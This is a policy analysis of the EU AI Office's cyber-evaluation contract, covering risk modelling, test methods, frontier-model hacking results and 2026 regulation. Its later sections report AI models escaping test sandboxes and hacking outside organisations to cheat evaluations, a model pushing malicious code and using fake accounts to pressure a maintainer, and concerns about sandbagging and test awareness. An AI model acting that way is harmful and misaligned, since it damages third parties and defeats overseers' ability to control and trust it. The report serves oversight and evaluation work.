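A wait of about five months between deadline and award is more normal. The Publications Office of the EU (2025) ran an IT tender of similar size, worth about €8.1 million. The deadline was 19 November 2025, and the office awarded the contract on 24 April 2026. FAR.AI's announcement also came a little over five months after the deadline for its tender, and Technopolis held its first project meeting even sooner.

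Capgemini may have waited to publicise a contract it had won earlier. Its release doesn't date the selection or the signature, and the lack of announcements about Lots 3 and 6 suggests that winners don't have to announce their contracts promptly.

A security check could also have slowed the award. Under the European Commission's rules for the Digital Europe Programme, bidders must assess the security issues their work raises, and the Commission can review the difficult cases. Tools for testing whether a model can break into computer systems might well need such a review. However, research on biological weapons might need one too, and that award took only five months.

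It seems less likely that the Commission rejected every bid and held a new competition. A new competition would normally have had a new number, but Capgemini cites the original number.

### What the money can buy

The €2 million budget is small compared with what the British government has paid for similar work. Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models and hires companies to help.

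Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's contracts website, lists one agreement for cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards and advice. It ran from 1 February to 25 April 2024 and was worth £293,151, or roughly €340,000. Lot 2's whole budget would pay for about six such contracts, or two a year over three years, with nothing left for workshops, new tools or briefings.

That price may have been high because there was no competition. The government said on Find a Tender, another British procurement site, that only one supplier could provide the services. The consortium had to bid in an open call, which should have kept its price down, and more companies offer this kind of testing now than in early 2024.

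Capgemini's own British contracts were larger. The institute hired Capgemini UK as a strategic partner from 19 December 2024 to 31 March 2025, in a contract worth £1,875,000 (Contracts Finder, 2025). That is about €2.2 million for less than three and a half months, slightly more than the entire estimated budget for Lot 2. The comparison is rough because the British contract covered help with evaluations in general, and cyber offence may have been a small part of that work.

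The British government's technology department (DSIT) had already hired Capgemini as a delivery partner for the institute in April 2024, for 11 months. DSIT's *Generative AI* (2024), the award notice, values the contract at £4 million. The department planned to order the work piece by piece, so £4 million may have been a ceiling rather than the amount it spent.

The budget also looks small in terms of staff. If the consortium charged €1,000 per person per day, €2 million would buy 2,000 working days, or about three people working full time for three years. Three good people can do a lot of risk modelling, adapt public tests and write briefings, but they would struggle to build several realistic mock networks, keep them up to date and also examine every important new model. The on-demand assessments are likely to be the hardest to fit in, because their number depends on what providers release.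 An uplift study with dozens of paid participants could use up much of a year's budget, so the AI Office will probably have to choose carefully which models to study this way.

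## How a model's capacity for cyberattack is assessed

If the AI Office asks the consortium whether a new model would make ransom attacks on hospitals more damaging, running the model on a mock network answers only part of the question. The analysts also need to know who carries out such attacks, how often the attacks fail today and how much a successful one costs, so they start with a scenario and some calculations.

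There are far too many possible scenarios to study them all in detail. SaferAI, which belongs to the consortium on chemical and biological risks, has published a way of choosing among them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines a scenario by its attacker, target and method of attack. It places attackers on a scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. It then drops combinations that are unrealistic, that duplicate another, or that AI would hardly affect, which leaves nine. The hospital case is close to one in which a gang from the middle of the scale steals and locks a small organisation's data. A related scenario has the same kind of gang attacking a large company, to explore whether AI lets attackers take on better-defended victims.

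The SaferAI team also favours attacks that have been common in the past, which gives the analysts better data. But their method could easily miss attacks that nobody could carry out before AI, because there are no past cases to study.

### From scenario to expected damage

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues multiply four estimates:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

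The figures in the hospital example are invented. Suppose 100 gangs attack hospitals, each makes 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs €1 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and €20 million of damage a year. If a model raises the success rate to 5%, the same 1,000 attempts produce 50 successes and €50 million of damage, an increase of €30 million a year.

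Murray and colleagues estimate the success rate by dividing an attack into steps and multiplying the chances of success at each one. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, and assume that an attack fails if any step fails. Say the hospital attack has three steps, and that gangs who reach each one get through it 40%, 25% and 20% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 2% of the time. If the model raises the three rates to 50%, 40% and 25%, the attack succeeds 5% of the time, and the estimated damage is two and a half times what it was, even though gangs still fail at each step at least half the time. If gangs get through one step only 1% of the time, the whole attack can't succeed more than 1% of the time, however much the model helps with the other steps.

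The SaferAI team used past incidents and published statistics to estimate the situation without AI. Little data was available on the effect of AI, so the team asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors for one scenario, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. The experts estimated how each factor would change if a model could solve a particular task from a public test. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a range for the total damage.

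The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, partly because a chance can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit. In the hospital example, if the model also attracted newcomers and 300 gangs took part, the damage would reach €150 million. With 1,000 gangs, it would reach €500 million. Testing the model can't settle which figure is right, because the number of gangs also depends on policing, how often hospitals pay and what else criminals could be doing.

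The damage figure is weak too, because a few disasters can account for most of the average. If 99% of successful attacks cost €100,000 each and 1% cost €90.1 million each, the average is €1 million. But with 20 successes a year, about four years in five would pass without a disaster, and an analyst who collected data in one of those years would put the average at €100,000.

Asking nine experts about every scenario would be slow, so the team also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of total risk were lower, and this gap grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. If the AI Office used simulated experts to save money, its risk figures for the most capable models would probably be too low.

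In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts who disagree can point to the estimate they think is wrong, which is hard to do with a verdict such as "high risk".

### Choosing a threshold

If the AI Office decided to tolerate no more than €40 million of expected damage a year in the hospital scenario, the success rate could be at most 4%, with the other factors unchanged. The consortium would then need to know what score on a mock network corresponds to a 4% success rate against real hospitals. Evidence for that link is scarce, and I expect most arguments with a provider would be about it.

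AI companies usually set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do rather than the damage it is expected to cause. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), one criterion for "Critical", OpenAI's highest cyber tier, is that a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from beginning to end. Testers can check that fairly directly. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never measures risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. For a contract of about €2 million, a capability threshold seems more practical, with a rough risk model to justify where the threshold is set.

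The analysts also have to choose what to compare the model with. SaferAI compares it with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. But if gangs can already use another model that gets them to 4%, a new one that gets them to 5% adds only €10 million a year. A provider would presumably prefer to compare its model with existing ones, but then a series of models could each add another €10 million without any of them looking dangerous.

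### What each kind of test can show

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. They measure what a model knows about security but are weak evidence of whether it can carry out an attack. Murray and colleagues reviewed 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two. They rejected many of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model for marking.

Isolated challenges require the model to perform a task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, it has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Success is easy to check, and testers can run the same challenge many times. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a large set of these challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, announced by Anthropic in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model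 could complete before April 2025.

Some challenges test only part of an attacker's job. The British institute and its American counterpart tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerability and measures whether it can turn that vulnerability into a working exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A high score therefore does not show whether the model could have found the vulnerability itself.

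Tests on real software fill that gap. Testers don't plant any flaws, so the model has to discover one or work out how to exploit a known one in a realistic setting. A previously unknown flaw can't have been in the training data, so success is hard to attribute to memorization. The drawback is that testers have to report any flaws the model finds, and once the manufacturer fixes them, the next model faces a different test.

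Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, test whether a model can combine its skills. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that the institute moved towards them because capture-the-flag exercises were too simple and rarely included defensive monitoring. The institute's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Counting steps helps compare models that never finish, since one may get much further than another.

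It also helps testers understand a failure. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range built to test attacks on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so testers learned little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. A month later, a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

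An uplift study, which compares people with and without the model, comes closest to producing the figure the risk model needs, but it is also the easiest kind of study to run with too few participants. Suppose 6 of 20 students break into a practice network without the model and 10 of 20 do so with it. Chance could easily produce a difference that large. Researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 50%. Students also differ from criminal gangs, and the provider may have replaced the model by the time the study is finished.

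### Two evaluations of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive cyber abilities, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It used 226 challenges on real software and hardware (FrontierCyber), a set of ten long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench), and 22 isolated challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
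|---|---|---|
| Real systems, all challenges solved | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |
| Real systems, "Easy" | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, "Medium" | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, "Hard" | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, "Elite" | 0% | 0% |
| Long scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Isolated: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
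| Isolated: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The tests on real systems showed a much bigger improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra than the isolated challenges did, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already close to the top score on two of the three kinds of challenge. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. For the browser test, however, the testers had switched off a protection that an attacker would normally also have to get past.

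Irregular assigned the difficulty labels by predicting how hard each challenge would be, but both models did better on "Hard" challenges than on "Medium" ones. Challenges that are hard for people may not be hard for models, so a threshold based on these labels would be unreliable.

AISI tested the same two models, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest range, Zero Energy. The range simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

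*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. At $168 each, the 1,000 attempts in the risk model's hospital example would cost $168,000 in total, or $1,680 per gang. Ten attempts a year would then be a very low estimate for any gang that could obtain such a model without its safeguards.

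Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company in some ways. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login details. The network had automated controls, but no security team was watching it. It was also smaller than most corporate networks, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. Thesis9 adds that the models had no internet access and that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

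Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI saw it beat a network with many standard defences every time. These findings seem to conflict, but they can both be right, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and the head start may have helped. A reference procedure for the AI Office would have to define "hardened" before any threshold could use the term.

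Evasion is the more important gap. It was the one skill in Irregular's tests that hardly improved, and Zero Energy had nobody watching for attacks, so it did not test whether a model could avoid detection by a security team. Neither evaluation shows how GPT-6 Astra would perform against defenders who detect the attack and respond.

### Why a low score does not prove safety

Some of the uncertainty is plain statistics. Suppose a model fails in all of 20 independent trials. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95% confidence, testers look for the rate *p* at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

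(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that succeeds 14% of the time would be very useful to a gang that can keep trying. More trials would help evaluators detect low success rates, but ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row. At Zero Energy's median price, those trials would cost about $50,000, which even a small contract could cover for one or two models. However, failed runs may cost more than successful ones because the model keeps working until its budget runs out.

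A model could fail 299 times on one network because of an unusual defence there, yet succeed elsewhere. Spreading the trials across several networks gives a better idea of what would happen in the real world, but each new network takes time to build, and AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

Small samples also make progress hard to measure. Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and its newer version in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for these success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so that difference alone could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real improvement. Publishing intervals with the scores, as NIST does for Kimi K3, lets readers judge whether a difference could be luck.

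#### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a test because the testers allowed it too few tokens. In AISI's tests, performance on The Last Ones kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected further improvement beyond it. A limit of 10 million would have led testers to underestimate the model's capability.

The instructions a model receives also affect its score. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark published in June, covers attacks on web applications and the spread of an attack through an internal network. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. An attacker who knows a little about the target could supply such hints.

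Evaluators test a model at several budgets and report how its score changes. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the model may be able to do better than the score shows. Evaluators can also match the budget to the scenario, since a state can pay for far more attempts than a small gang.

Test results also go out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat even the faster trend. At 4.7 months, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a test that was far too hard for the best model in January might give the AI Office no useful information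 by December.

#### Saturated tests, leaks and cheating

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then can't distinguish a good model from a much better one, as happened with two kinds of isolated challenge in Irregular's evaluation. Evaluators can build harder tests or acknowledge that the old one is no longer useful, as Anthropic did after testing whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. The score was within the range associated with the company's threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

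Models usually score higher on test tasks that have leaked into their training data. Leaks can also make a dangerous new model look safe by comparison, if a less capable older model has memorised the tasks and the new one has not. Keeping tests private reduces this problem, as does using tasks that depend on software flaws nobody has found yet.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. During one AISI cyber evaluation, an error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for such attempts, but warns that it may miss some. People therefore have to read at least a sample of the records before trusting a score, whether high or low.

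Testing models without internet access is safer, but it may underestimate some of their abilities because real attackers have that access. AISI originally allowed access for that reason. After agents acted against real people during a test, it tightened the controls and added live monitoring, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

#### Deliberate underperformance

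A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the British institute's position at the end of 2025 was that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but there was no evidence yet that they attempted it spontaneously. That finding predates every model in the evaluations above, so it offers little reassurance about them.

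In December 2025 AISI also published an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares models that hide their abilities and another tries to identify them. Testers can also run simpler checks, such as seeing whether a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, or whether its score jumps after a little extra training on similar tasks. This training requires much deeper access to the model than an ordinary customer has.

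#### Models that suspect a test

A model may also suspect that it is being tested. This matters most in an alignment evaluation, which measures how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it breaks a rule when it has the chance. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

In its automated behavioural audits, Anthropic measures how often internal evidence links a model's awareness of being tested to an actual choice it made. The figure was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objected that the company said little about how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Researchers could investigate this by varying how obviously a scenario is a test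 and comparing the results. They would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less when the test measures hacking ability. Testers usually tell the model to attack, and a capture-the-flag exercise is obviously a test, but a model that recognises this can still perform at its full ability. Suspicion becomes a problem if the model also has some reason to underperform.

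*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its human targets were simulated. It recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed nobody was real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment and monitoring afterwards, when the model is dealing with real users. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on tests of models before deployment, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

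### From ability to risk

The same abilities can produce very different amounts of damage. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. An attacker gets less help from a version with strong safeguards than from one without them, although a test of the underlying model would give the same score for both.

In the hospital example, suppose safeguards and identity checks keep 80 of the 100 gangs from getting the model's help. Those 80 still succeed 2% of the time, or 16 times a year, while the other 20 succeed 5% of the time, or 10 times a year. The total damage is €26 million a year, so the model adds €6 million instead of €30 million.

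Estimates of how many gangs the safeguards would stop are also uncertain. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. However, the testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work might deter an amateur but not a well-organised gang. Murray and colleagues cautiously assumed that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities.

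Limiting access also works only for a while. AISI found that GLM-5.2, whose parameters anyone can download, got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. If that gap persists, restricting a model gives hospitals some months to prepare before attackers can run a similarly capable one on their own computers.

Defenders can use that time, and the same kind of model, to find their own weaknesses. AISI used AI models to look for mistakes in the setup of its cloud systems and fixed the ones they found. But the methods that took more human effort gave more useful results, and a hospital with two IT staff may not be able to spare that effort. If better defences brought the success rate down from 5% to 3%, damage in the example without safeguards would fall from €50 million to €30 million, even though the model would be no less capable.

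### Reporting the result

In the invented example, suppose the consortium runs the model without safeguards 20 times on several mock hospital networks, and the model succeeds 7 times. Its success rate is 35%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 59%. The analysts shouldn't put 35% into the risk model, because real hospitals have staff who may notice an attack and the mock networks have none. After discussing the differences, the experts estimate that gangs using the model would succeed in 3% to 8% of real attempts. The expected damage is then €30 million to €80 million a year, a range that includes the €40 million threshold.

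A useful report would give the AI Office that range and state that the test has not settled the matter. It would record the exact version of the model, the test conditions, and anything that went wrong, such as the setup error in Zero Energy. It would report the damage with safeguards separately, with the evidence that the safeguards work. It would also identify the experiment most likely to narrow the range, which in this case would probably be another set of runs with a security team defending the networks.

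## Cyber-capable models and the start of EU enforcement in 2026

Between the close of bidding in August 2025 and Capgemini's announcement in November 2026, AI models became good enough at hacking for governments to argue over who could use them. In July 2026, models also attacked real targets during the kind of tests the AI Office has hired the consortium to do.

### Who in Europe could use Claude Mythos

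On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had gone unnoticed for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

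Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws before attackers found them. All 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, are based in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic did not name them in the announcement, so some may have been European.

A European hospital could benefit from this without access to the model, because Microsoft's fix for a Windows flaw reaches everyone who installs the update. But nobody in the programme had much reason to examine appointment software that only a few European hospitals use.

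In a committee debate on 6 May, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) said that EU rules were not enough to deal with the security risks of such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports that on 19 May the main political groups warned the full Parliament about depending on foreign companies for these models.

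It was unclear whether the AI Act applied to Mythos, the model that worried MEPs most, because its provider had not released it. The Act covers models on the EU market and AI systems whose output people use in the EU. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* finds it uncertain whether the Act would cover a model that nobody in the EU can use but that someone elsewhere uses to hack European systems.

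The American company Anthropic declined a meeting with MEPs and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI, its American competitor, by contrast offered the Commission access to its own new model. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure.

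Anthropic changed course at the end of May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, citing unnamed people, that the company had told the Commission it would let ENISA into the programme. A day later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, many in industries such as power, water and health care. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

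Anthropic would not disclose the countries. The Financial Times listed 14, according to IDM, an Australian trade publication. Eight are European: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. If organisations in the seven EU countries on that list got the model, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the model was not on the EU market, because the Commission's definition includes access through a programming interface.

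#### The American order of 12 June

Ten days after the expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was a commercial model with strong safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of users.

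Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and objected that the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The US government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. For 18 days, European companies that had built Fable 5 into their work had to do without it because of a US decision that the EU could do little about.

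#### ENISA's access

ENISA's access took much longer than the June reports suggested. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published by Euronews on 7 July, reported that the agency had already gained restricted access, but this access had probably been agreed and not yet provided. Techzine reported around September that ENISA had only recently begun testing, and quoted a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirming that the agency had Mythos 5. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, and the American order had interrupted the talks.

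ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence. It did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version by then. In October Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing partners into a new programme that includes Mythos 5.1 at every level of access. If ENISA is still a partner, it has probably been able to use that version since then.

ENISA's access to Mythos does not necessarily help the AI Office. ENISA can use the model to look for vulnerabilities in European systems, but the AI Office has to judge whether Anthropic is controlling the model's risks, and a licence for defensive work may not cover attacks on a mock network. CMS wrote that it was unclear whether the AI Office had had access to Mythos, and the statement in Techzine mentions only ENISA.

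### The Action Plan of July 2026

The Commission presented its response on 7 July, a week after the American controls ended. Henna Virkkunen argued that AI had changed the economics of hacking. She said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that a major software vulnerability costs more than €1 million on the grey market, while a model can build an exploit in minutes or hours for the price of the computing power.

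The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is frank about dependence on other countries. It observes that companies develop the most advanced cyber abilities mainly outside the EU, and that opaque, foreign-led processes often determine who can use them. Its first two parts, on making advanced AI safe to use and on preparing for attacks, contain six key actions:

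| Action | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to evaluate AI models, including for cybersecurity | Commission | 2027 |
| Blueprint for access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Commission, with ENISA | End of 2026 |
| Secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |
| Guidance on AI-powered threats and on using AI safely in security work | ENISA | From the third quarter of 2026 |
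| Better tools and practices for managing vulnerabilities | Commission, member states, ENISA and industry | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign to fix critical open-source software | ENISA, with others | End of 2026 |

The third part is about building European technology. It includes a Grand Challenge that will support developing an AI system to help security teams fix vulnerabilities, because AI is improving faster at finding flaws than at repairing them.

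#### Two kinds of testing

The evaluation capacity will examine how dangerous a model is and whether its provider's safeguards work, while the secure platform will examine how useful a model is to defenders, for example in spotting an intruder on an electricity company's network. The Action Plan says the platform is not for checking compliance with the AI Act.

Participants will bring their own access keys to the platform and pay their own costs. A water company that Anthropic has refused access to Mythos would therefore be unable to test the model in the platform's safe environment. It could still test models that anyone can download, which the plan repeatedly encourages defenders to use.

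The evaluation capacity overlaps more with Capgemini's contract, but it will mainly serve providers. The Commission wants to give them a European choice of outside evaluator because most of the leading ones are based elsewhere. Under the Code of Practice, any report from such an evaluator goes to the AI Office with the provider's own Model Report. The Capgemini consortium works directly for the AI Office, so its tests don't depend on a provider hiring it.

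The capacity will not certify models. Virkkunen hopes to have it running by 2027, and until then the consortium may be the AI Office's main outside source of cyber evaluations made within the EU. The Commission plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code. These criteria would help the office distinguish rigorous reports from superficial ones.

#### Was the plan timid?

In *Le timide plan de l'UE face aux modèles IA spécialisés en cybersécurité*, the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique called the plan timid, objecting that it only states intentions and gives the Commission no power to constrain models that are mostly American. Bertuzzi similarly found little in the plan beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies.

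The Commission maintains that the EU already has the laws it needs. Virkkunen said that no new legislation would accompany the plan and that the Commission would concentrate on implementing existing rules (Tar, 2026, *EU cybersecurity, AI action plan focuses on implementation, not new legislation*). The AI Act covers the models, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle flaws in their products, and the NIS2 Directive sets security rules for critical sectors such as energy and health. Some member states still had to put NIS2 into effect, which Virkkunen called urgent. A new law would also have taken years, while the Commission would be able to fine model providers in less than four weeks.

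That is a good answer on dangerous models. Whatever the plan contains, the Commission can act under the AI Act if an American company sells a model in the EU without controlling its risks.

The AI Act is less useful for securing access to powerful models. It does not give a European hospital or ENISA a right to use one for defence, and the planned Blueprint will be guidance that creates no new obligations. The Blueprint will suggest criteria for deciding which organisations should get access, and how the EU should respond if a provider or a foreign government withdraws it, as happened in June. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states, but this would not have helped against an American export ban.

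Europe could avoid that problem by building its own advanced models, though the planned funding is modest. The EU is putting about €200 million into research on AI for cybersecurity and the security of AI by the end of its current long-term budget. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for Project Glasswing alone. Virkkunen acknowledged that advanced models need far more investment than public money can provide and called for private capital. Aura Salla, a Finnish MEP, argued that Europe's dependence comes less from models than from the infrastructure they run on. If so, Europe could build a good model and still depend on others for computing power.

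### Tests that reached real targets

Two weeks after the Commission presented its plan, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken into another company. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Stan reports that the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation by stealing from Hugging Face.

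The known harm is the intrusion itself. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) describes the platform as compromised but mentions no damage to its users. Still, a company with an intruder in its live systems has to find out what the intruder saw and changed, which can take a lot of work and money.

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, called Europe's response "silence".

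Benifei has a point, because OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether an internal test that ended in an attack on an American company counts as one, and OpenAI may have told the AI Office something privately. But if the EU first learned of the attack from a blog post, the reporting system didn't work in a case very close to the kind it was designed for. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for that, as its enforcement powers were due to take effect in less than two weeks.

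#### The British test

Also in July, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI describes the case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and says no harm resulted.

The potential harm was much greater. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects and decide which contributions to accept. If a maintainer gives in to what looks like a crowd of impatient users, the malicious code can reach everyone who installs the next version.

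AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so a simple misunderstanding about who was real does not explain the attacks well. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour has improved. In its assessment of the incident, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

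Anthropic reported a similar problem on 31 July, when it said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

These incidents are a warning for the consortium as well as for providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have some of the most experienced testers in the world, yet models attacked outsiders during tests at all three. The consortium will run similar tests for the Commission on a small budget. If one of these tests damaged a European company, the Commission would have to explain why its contractor had caused the kind of harm it was supposed to help prevent. The €2 million therefore also has to cover isolating the test computers and monitoring the models while they work.

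### Vulnerabilities and actual attacks

Neither July incident involved a criminal, so the figures for software flaws give a better idea of what attackers did in 2026. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The article cites the security firm VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

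The steady share suggests that most of the extra flaws have not led to attacks. Defenders probably found many of them by searching with AI, as Project Glasswing was set up to do.

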